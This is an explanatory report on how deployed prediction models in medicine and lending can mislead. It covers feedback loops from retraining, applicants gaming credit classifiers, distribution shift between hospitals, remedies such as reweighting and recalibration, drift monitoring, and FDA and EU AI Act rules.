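| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

In the last row, a fall in AUROC can mean that patients are benefiting. If doctors begin to treat the patients classified as high-risk and the treatment works, fewer of them suffer the predicted outcome, so the classifier seems to have become worse. A hospital that stopped using the classifier for that reason would harm its patients.

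Another common measure is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting, a classifier that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed any patient's chances, either because the treatment stayed the same or because changing it had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, calibration does reveal a change, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive after a prediction of 40%. But a treatment that saves lives can also cause a loss of calibration, so the hospital has to look at the direction of the error and rule out other causes.

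Real hospitals rarely meet all of these assumptions. Past treatment usually varied between patients, and other policies may change at the same time. The table is therefore not a general tool for monitoring, but the result does show that accuracy after deployment does not prove benefit.

### Retraining on the classifier's own effects

Retraining can entrench the harm, because the new records include the effects of the old predictions. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. The classifier predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not receive ECMO, and they die. After retraining,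 it predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the records will not show that it could now save such patients.

Once the hospital withholds ECMO, the records look the same for a patient the treatment would have saved and one who would have died anyway. The records therefore couldn't show that the prediction was right, even if it was. For this reason, *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that self-fulfilling predictions obstruct learning even when they don't change the outcome.

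With alarms, the bias is in the opposite direction. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) gives an example in which the risk of a bad outcome rises smoothly with one measurement, from 38% to 62%. A classifier raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 50%, and staff then prevent the outcome every time. By the example's formula, the share of bad outcomes falls from 50% to about 22%. (The paper prints 1/33, which does not follow from the formula.) But in the new records, people with high measurements never have a bad outcome. A retrained classifier will classify them as safe and raise no alarms, and the share of bad outcomes will return to 50%. Retraining again would bring the alarms back, so the classifier would alternate like the traffic forecast.

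An alarm should predict what would happen if it were not in use. Boeken and colleagues call this the baseline predictor and write it as the expected outcome given the features and do(D = 0), where D = 0 means that the system is not in use. They show that data collected while the system is in use do not determine this predictor without randomised experiments or further assumptions.

One solution is to record the variables through which the system affects the outcome. Suppose alarms affect the outcome only by leading staff to give a certain drug. The developer can use current records to learn how the outcome depends on the features and the drug. Older records show how often staff used to give the drug to similar patients. Combining the two gives the baseline risk. This works only if the recorded variables account for the whole difference between the two periods, and if similar patients sometimes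 received the drug and sometimes did not.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes a simpler approach, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the ECMO example, this would prevent the drop from 9% to 0%. But if the hospital followed its rule strictly, the only informative cases would be old ones, from before any improvement in the technology.

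### Applicants who change their features

The people whom a classifier judges may also respond to it. To get a loan, for example, a bank's applicants may change whatever the bank looks at. An applicant who finds a better-paid job changes a causal feature, so the chance of repayment rises along with the prediction. Changing a mere indicator improves only the prediction, and researchers call this gaming. The study of how people respond to classifiers is called strategic classification.

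Perdomo and colleagues treat gaming a classifier as a special case of their theory. In their simulations of credit scoring, applicants alter features such as the number of open credit lines without changing whether they repay. Repeated retraining can still settle on a stable classifier if applicants respond weakly enough. The bank and applicants then stop adjusting to each other, but nobody becomes more likely to repay.

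In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) study when a classifier should use only causal features. In their model, applicants know the classifier and will change their features, within a fixed budget, to win approval. A hidden variable influences both the outcome and the indicators.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants repay if they earn at least 40,000 a year, or at least 30,000 if they have relatives who can help. The bank cannot observe the relatives, but applicants with an address in an expensive district have them more often. Consider two rules:

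- **Income only:** the bank requires 40,000 from everyone. At first, it refuses some applicants who would have repaid. If everyone who earns at least 30,000 can and does raise their income to 40,000, all of them will win approval and repay. Everyone whom the bank still refuses would have defaulted, so it makes no errors.
- **Income and address:** the bank accepts 30,000 from applicants with a good address. Some applicants without helpful relatives rent a mailbox in the expensive district, receive a loan and default.

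The first theorem generalises the income-only rule. If the hidden variable can change the outcome only within a limited range of the causal features, and applicants are willing to change their features enough to leave that range, some causal classifier makes no errors after they adapt. It still makes none if they become willing to make larger changes.

The indicator may still be worth using when budgets are smaller. If applicants in the example can raise their income by only 5,000, the income-only rule still rejects people who earn 32,000 and have helpful relatives. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, the best classifier relied on the spurious feature when budgets were small, gave it less weight as budgets grew, and eventually gave it no weight.

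Their second theorem covers cases where the hidden variable affects the chance of repayment at every income and the bank trains its classifier on records from before applicants adapt. In these cases, the loss of the best causal classifier stays below a fixed limit. The loss of a classifier that uses all features has no such limit, because applicants can make the indicators arbitrarily misleading. But the causal classifier doesn't use the information the indicators carry about the hidden variable, so it may have the higher loss if applicants change little. This is the same trade-off between average and worst-case error that arose earlier.

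Both theorems assume that when a recorded causal feature changes, the feature itself has changed. An applicant who forges a payslip changes the recorded income but not the actual income. In practice, a causal feature protects the bank only if applicants cannot easily fake it.

Applicants may lose or gain when a bank anticipates how they will respond to its lending rule. Góis and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the bank becomes stricter, which hurts applicants who care only about approval. But the stricter rule also leads some applicants to improve their finances instead of gaming the test, so those who would suffer from a loan they can't repay, for example by losing their home, can be better off.

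### When a forecast is enough

These problems don't arise if acting on a prediction leaves what it predicts unchanged. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of weather forecasts, which have no effect on whether it rains. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella therefore needs only the probability of rain, which can be estimated from something that is merely correlated with rain.

In the earlier barometer example, the probability of a storm was 72% after a low reading and 12% after a normal one. Suppose that getting soaked is six times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. A walker should then take an umbrella when the probability of a storm exceeds one in seven, or about 14%, which means taking it after low readings and leaving it at home after normal ones. The walker needs to know that umbrellas keep people dry, but this is familiar and does not have to be estimated from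 the data. Carrying the umbrella will not make the forecast fail, although tampering with the barometer could.

The same classifier can suit one use and not another. The pneumonia classifier would have been good for forecasting deaths under existing care, and for that purpose it was right to count asthma as a sign of lower risk. It became dangerous only when used to decide how to change that care. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that causal methods may be unnecessary for a model that only estimates risk, but they warn that feedback can arise once the model influences treatment, even indirectly.

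Predicting outcomes can even be the better way to choose whom to treat. Ideally, a company would show an advertisement to the customers whose behaviour it would change most. *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022) compares two ways of finding such people. One estimates each person's treatment effect, the difference between their outcomes with and without treatment. The other predicts only the outcome. Estimating the effect may require two predictions, each with its own random error. Predicting the outcome requires only one, but it introduces bias because the outcome is a slightly different quantity from the effect. With limited data, the extra random error can cause more wrong decisions than the bias.

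In this invented example, a company can afford to advertise to only one of two groups. It has tested the advertisement on 100 people in each group and has records of 100 others in each group who did not see it.

| | Buy without the advertisement | Buy with it | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Occasional customers | 2% | 3% | 1 point |

The company should choose the regular customers. Because of chance, it will choose the wrong group about 28% of the time if it compares the estimated effects, but less than 1% of the time if it compares only the purchase rates of people who saw the advertisement. To cut the first method's error rate to 5%, it would need nearly 800 people for every 100 it has now.

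Outcome prediction works here because the group that buys more also responds more. Fernández-Loría and Provost list three conditions that favour it: outcomes correlate with effects, as they do here; data on what people do under the alternative treatment are scarce; and moving the decision threshold can correct part of the bias. They report that outcome prediction excelled at selecting people in a real online advertising application. They conclude that companies may sometimes choose well without any data on how people behave when treated.

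If the regular customers bought at a rate of 14% with or without the advertisement, outcome prediction would still select them, and more data would make that mistake more certain. The radiotherapy example is similar, because the patients with the best predicted survival gain nothing from treatment. In the pneumonia records, by contrast, patients with asthma had a low risk because treatment helped them so much. Outcomes are therefore a good guide to effects only for some treatments, depending on how they work, and we cannot learn that from records made under a single policy alone.

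## Deciding whether and how to deploy a classifier

Butler and colleagues' hypothetical sepsis model fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Its developers could have found the cause before deployment by asking what differs between the two hospitals and which mechanism each difference affects.

Suppose a model trained at one hospital predicts sepsis from body temperature alone, and the thermometers at a second hospital read 1 °C too low. The two hospitals have similar patients. The training data included no readings of 36 °C, and the model makes the same prediction for 36 °C as for 37 °C.

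| True temperature | Share of patients | Risk of sepsis | Reading, first hospital | Reading, second hospital | Predicted risk, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 °C | 60% | 2% | 37 °C | 36 °C | 2% |
| 38 °C | 30% | 10% | 38 °C | 37 °C | 2% |
| 39 °C | 10% | 40% | 39 °C | 38 °C | 10% |

The model alerts staff when the predicted risk exceeds 6%. Of every 1,000 patients, 82 have sepsis. The model catches 70 of them (85%) at the first hospital but only 40 (49%) at the second.

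### What may change and which features would mislead

Butler and colleagues sort the sources of change into three groups: the patients; how a hospital admits, treats and measures them; and the definitions doctors use. Developers can go through these groups with people who know the second hospital. Suppose the full sepsis model also uses age and whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood.

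| Possible difference at the second hospital | Mechanism it touches | Features that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | Who comes to the hospital | None, if age and the other relevant causes are in the data |
| Different thermometers | How a temperature becomes a reading | Temperature reading |
| Doctors order blood cultures at an earlier stage | How suspicion becomes an order | Blood culture order |
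| A newer definition of sepsis | How a patient's condition becomes a label | Possibly all of them |

The case in the last row has occurred in medicine. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, they replaced criteria based on signs of inflammation with criteria based on signs of failing organs, so some patients gained or lost the label without any change in their health.

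The blood culture resembles the donepezil prescription in another of Butler and colleagues' examples, which is about predicting severe dementia within two years. Some clinics prescribe this drug only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there suggests that severe dementia is near. Other clinics prescribe it at the earliest signs. A model trained on data from the first kind of clinic would raise false alarms at the second.

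A feature can also mislead even when its own mechanism stays the same. Suppose a specialised hospital admits only very ill patients, and a model trained there predicts which heart failure patients will return. Patients with severe asthma may have been admitted because of the asthma, so their heart failure is milder on average, and the model learns that asthma lowers the risk. A community hospital with looser admission rules would not show the same pattern. Developers therefore need to include the admission rule in the causal graph as well as the features.

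They also need to ask whether staff will act on the predictions in a way that changes the outcome, as hospitals would have done by sending home pneumonia patients with asthma.

### Testing on data that contain the change

More test cases from the first hospital cannot reveal the fault, because the same thermometers produced them. The developers need data from the second hospital, and even a small sample can help them locate the change. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, propose a test that works through a causal graph one variable at a time:

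1. Take a variable and find its direct causes in the graph.
2. Weight the cases so that these causes have the same distribution at both sites.
3. Test whether the variable's average still differs. If it does, the variable's own mechanism has probably changed.

In the sepsis example, the average reading is one degree lower at the second hospital, both among patients with sepsis and among those without it. Because the difference is the same in both groups, it suggests that the thermometer is the cause. Staff can confirm this by measuring the same patients with both hospitals' thermometers, as Cai and colleagues did with two versions of ultrasound software.

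Real changes usually affect several things at once. Schrouff and colleagues applied their test to a program that identifies skin conditions, trained on cases from two US states and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The gap in accuracy between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to 13. The test detected changes in the patients' ages, in how common some conditions were at a given age and sex, and in the images themselves. The researchers again found several changes when they compared general intensive-care units with cardiac ones, probably because the reason for admission, which the data lacked, influenced everything else.

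The test has limited power in small samples, so it may miss a variable that has changed. It also depends on the graph, and it can't be used on variables that one of the hospitals does not record.

A further check is to test the whole model at the second site. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, built models of heart disease risk at two large hospital systems and tested each model at the other. The models that performed best at the other hospital were also among the best at their original hospital, but models that were nearly the best at their original hospital ranged from good to bad at the other. Adding recorded diagnoses helped most. Adding measurements lowered most models' performance at the other hospital. Different equipment would produce this drop, but different testing habits could too.

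The developers should look at results for separate groups of patients as well, since classifiers that do better on average can do worse on a large subset. Schrouff and colleagues also suggest running the model at the new site for a while without letting it influence care.

### Why reweighting is the wrong remedy here

Reweighting makes the training data resemble the new site. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, give the usual weight for a case with features x:

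r(x) = P(x at the new site) / P(x at the old site)

In the sepsis example, readings of 37 °C make up 60% of cases at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so each training case with that reading gets a weight of 0.5. Cases at 38 °C get a weight of one third, and cases at 39 °C get zero. The training data has no cases at 36 °C, so weighting cannot make up for their absence.

The weights do not change the model's predictions. Patients with the same reading get the same weight whether or not they have sepsis, so 2% of the weighted training cases at 37 °C still have it, compared with 10% of patients with that reading at the second hospital. The weights also remove the wrong patients, because those who read 39 °C at the first hospital now get zero weight even though they resemble the second hospital's patients at 38 °C.

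Reweighting is meant for covariate shift, where only the mix of readings changes. Suppose a third hospital has accurate thermometers but sicker patients, with 10% of them at 38 °C and 30% at 39 °C. A model that gives each temperature its own risk needs no correction there. But a cruder model might group both temperatures as "fever". At the first hospital, 17.5% of patients with a fever have sepsis, compared with 32.5% at the third. Weighting the first hospital's cases at 38 °C by one third and those at 39 °C by 3 raises its rate to 32.5%, which matches the third hospital's.

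This correction makes the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. With the weights, 400 patients with a fever give an estimate about as precise as 171 unweighted ones would.

Weights can also correct for selection. In the heart failure example, Butler and colleagues divide each case's weight by the probability that the hospital would admit such a patient. This removes the misleading link between asthma and milder heart failure, but it requires data on people the hospital turned away, or other knowledge of how admission works.

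### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what each remedy would achieve for the temperature model at the second hospital.

| Remedy | Sepsis cases caught | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | Nothing |
| Reweight the training cases | 49% | Readings from the second hospital |
| Recalibrate the predicted risks | 49% | Readings and diagnoses from the second hospital |
| Recalibrate the thermometer readings | 85% | Some patients measured with both thermometers |
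| Abstain on unfamiliar readings | 49% | Nothing |
| Drop temperature | The model can no longer tell patients apart | Other features to replace it |
| Retrain | 85% | Readings and diagnoses from the second hospital |

By "recalibration", Butler and colleagues mean adjusting the measurement, which here is adding one degree to each reading. Statisticians often use the word for adjusting the predicted risks until they match the observed frequencies. At the second hospital, this second kind of recalibration would raise the lower prediction from 2% to 4.7% and the higher one from 10% to 40%. The predictions would then be right on average, but the model would still give patients at 36 °C and 37 °C the same risk, so it would miss the same cases.

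That correction also needs little data. If the difference between the two thermometers varies by about 0.3 degrees from patient to patient, 36 patients are enough to estimate the average difference with a standard error of 0.05 degrees, and the estimate doesn't require their diagnoses. Retraining reaches the same result in this example, but it takes far more data. Estimating the 40% risk at a reading of 38 °C with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 96 patients with that reading, which means collecting diagnoses for about 960 patients in all. Butler and colleagues add that privacy law may prevent retraining at the new site, partly because a retrained model might memorise personal information.

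Abstaining, or withholding a prediction for unusual cases, would withhold the correct predictions here and keep the wrong ones. The only unfamiliar reading is 36 °C, and the predictions for those patients happen to be correct, whereas patients at 37 °C and 38 °C have familiar readings and wrong predictions. The unfamiliar readings are still useful as a warning about the whole model. Since 60% of the patients have one, a hospital could reasonably switch the model off until it finds out why there are so many.

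Dropping a feature is more attractive when other features carry similar information. A feature in a photograph isn't stored in its own column, so developers can't simply delete it. Butler and colleagues discuss programs that detect skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Developers can instead paint over the marks with an image generator, or train on images from many clinics with different marking habits.

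Sometimes the developers should add a measurement instead. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) discusses traits that influence both a disease and the measurement used to detect it. Obesity, for instance, can thicken the heart muscle and also affects the electrical recording of the heartbeat. A classifier given only the recording learns a relationship that holds for one mix of patients. Adding body mass index as an input lets it learn a relationship that still holds when the mix changes.

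In one of their simulations, 40% of the training patients had such a trait. Once more than 80% of the new patients had it, the classifier that ignored the trait did worse than guessing, while the one that used it remained as accurate as possible. The researchers chose an extreme case, in which the trait reversed the meaning of the measurement, and in a second simulation the trait made almost no difference. They also found that including the trait can do harm if only a hidden common cause links it to the disease and that link changes. Developers therefore need some idea of how a feature arises to decide safely whether to include it.

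For the sepsis model, the extra feature could be the type of thermometer. The model could then learn a separate relationship for each type, but only if its training data included patients measured with each type.

### When dropping a feature pays

The thermometer is easy to correct, but the blood culture order is not, because it depends on doctors' habits. Suppose doctors at the first hospital order a culture mainly when they suspect sepsis. At some other hospitals, patients who obviously have sepsis go straight to intensive care, where the model does not receive the orders, while ordinary wards routinely order cultures for patients who turn out to be well. The link between the order and sepsis would then reverse.

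Suppose the model makes the following numbers of errors per 1,000 patients:

| | Same ordering habits | Order carries no information | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the order as a feature | 80 | 160 | 280 |
| Without it | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Without the feature, the classifier makes 120 errors in every case, which is 40 more than it makes with the feature wherever habits are the same. If the probability that the link has reversed at the next hospital is p, and nothing else has changed, the expected number of errors with the feature is 80 + 200p.

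| Probability of a reversal | Expected errors with the feature | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 120 |
| 20% | 120 | 120 |
| 40% | 160 | 120 |

Dropping the feature therefore reduces the average number of errors only if a reversal is more likely than 20%. In general, the threshold is

p* = G / (G + L)

where G is the number of errors the feature saves when the link holds, here 40, and L is the number it adds when the link fails, here 160. If the order merely became uninformative instead of misleading, L would be 40 and the threshold 50%. When a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm, the developers should put the costs of the errors into the formula in place of their number.

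The threshold also depends on how quickly the hospital would detect a reversal, so good monitoring makes it reasonable to keep riskier features. If the hospital detected the reversal a quarter of the way through the period and switched to the model without the feature, the additional errors would fall from 160 to 40, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

Developers rarely know p. If they have data from many hospitals, they can count how often the link reversed, but a count of two in twenty leaves a wide margin of error and does not cover unprecedented changes. For the dementia model, Butler and colleagues advise keeping the unstable feature if it lowers accuracy elsewhere only slightly and dropping it if it lowers accuracy a lot, but they admit that it is hard to predict which will happen. They suggest a stress test to find out how sensitive the model is.

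Developers can often do better by asking the next hospital how it orders cultures. With a 10% chance of a reversal, always using the feature gives 100 expected errors and never using it gives 120. Using it only where ordering habits match gives 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 120 = 84. For this, the developers need only one fact about one mechanism, not a complete causal model.

### What monitoring can and cannot detect

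A hospital can watch for changes after deployment by comparing recent inputs with the training data. This detects some harmless changes and misses some harmful ones.

| Change | Do the inputs change? | Are the predictions still right? |
|---|---|---|
| More patients with a fever, accurate thermometers | Yes | Yes |
| Thermometers that read one degree low | Yes | No |
| A new definition of sepsis | No | No |

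*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of academic and industry writing, warns that the shifts such methods detect may not affect a model's performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor designed to flag harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones, and proves that it does both. No such guarantee is possible for the change in the last row of the table, because it leaves the unlabelled data the same.

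In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) show how common monitors behave in that situation. Using a survey of technology workers, they trained a classifier to predict who had sought treatment for a mental health condition. Its most important feature was how much the condition interfered with work. They then fitted a causal model to the survey and used it to generate new data, weakening the link between interference and treatment by half over 20 steps. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell from 0.78 to 0.69.

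- A statistical test on the three most important features found no significant change at any step.
- A monitor that compresses all the features and checks how well it can reconstruct them never raised an alarm.
- A monitor that looks for the largest change in any of the 22 features raised an alarm in 14 of the 21 samples. Two of these alarms came at the second and fourth steps, when precision was still 0.78 and 0.80.

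The researchers changed only how the features produce the label, so there was no change for the input monitors to detect, and their 14 alarms were false. The experiment shows that whether these monitors raise an alarm reveals little about whether the predictions are still right. It does not show that the monitors are bad at detecting changes in the inputs.

Labels solve this problem only once they arrive. Lafrance and colleagues also simulated 300 new cases a day and a monitor that raises an alarm when precision drops by more than five percentage points.

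| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | About day 10 |
| One week | About day 17 |
| One month | None in the five weeks simulated |
| One year | None in the five weeks simulated |

With a delay of one month, the alarm would have come around day 40 if the simulation had continued. By then the classifier would have made about 9,000 predictions since the first signs appeared.

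Lafrance and colleagues recommend using the simulated data before deployment to find out how much a mechanism can change before precision falls below an acceptable level. With a limit of 0.70, the link between interference and treatment could weaken by about a third, although repeated runs gave estimates from 21% to 44%. The links for the four next most important features could weaken by half without precision falling below the limit. This kind of stress test shows which relationship to watch, but not whether it has begun to change. A rough causal model may be enough for this purpose, because the estimate only moved to about 40% when the researchers deliberately added an implausible arrow to the causal graph.

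The easiest way to monitor the sepsis model without statistics is for the hospital to require its equipment department to report new thermometers, measure a few patients with both the old and new ones, and tell the developers when it adopts a new definition or ordering policy. Comparing inputs can then help catch changes that nobody reported, and regularly sampling promptly confirmed diagnoses can help catch changes that don't affect the inputs.

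### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the makers of medical devices plan for some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025, recommends that such a plan contain three things:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
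- an assessment of their impact

The FDA reviews the plan with the application to market the device. The maker can then carry out the modifications in the plan without a new submission for each. The guidance describes what to submit and does not require every device to have such a plan.

The maker of a sepsis model could propose a plan to correct for new thermometers, stating how many patients to measure with both the old and new devices and how accurate the corrected model must be. The plan would not cover unforeseen changes, such as a new definition of sepsis.

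Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's explanatory page *Article 15*, their instructions for use must also state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. If the provider measured accuracy only at the first hospital, the second hospital would learn little from that figure about how the sepsis model will perform with its own thermometers.

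These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second date applies to a sepsis model that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body's approval. The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk rules apply directly, but kept medical devices among them. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) records the disappointment of the industry, which had wanted to meet the requirements through the existing law on medical devices. The Commission may still limit particular duties where that law already gives equivalent protection.

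The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on these plans, including a template.

The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A sepsis model that a private hospital installs in 2027 could therefore remain outside these rules for years, even if the hospital replaces every thermometer, because new thermometers would not change the model's design.
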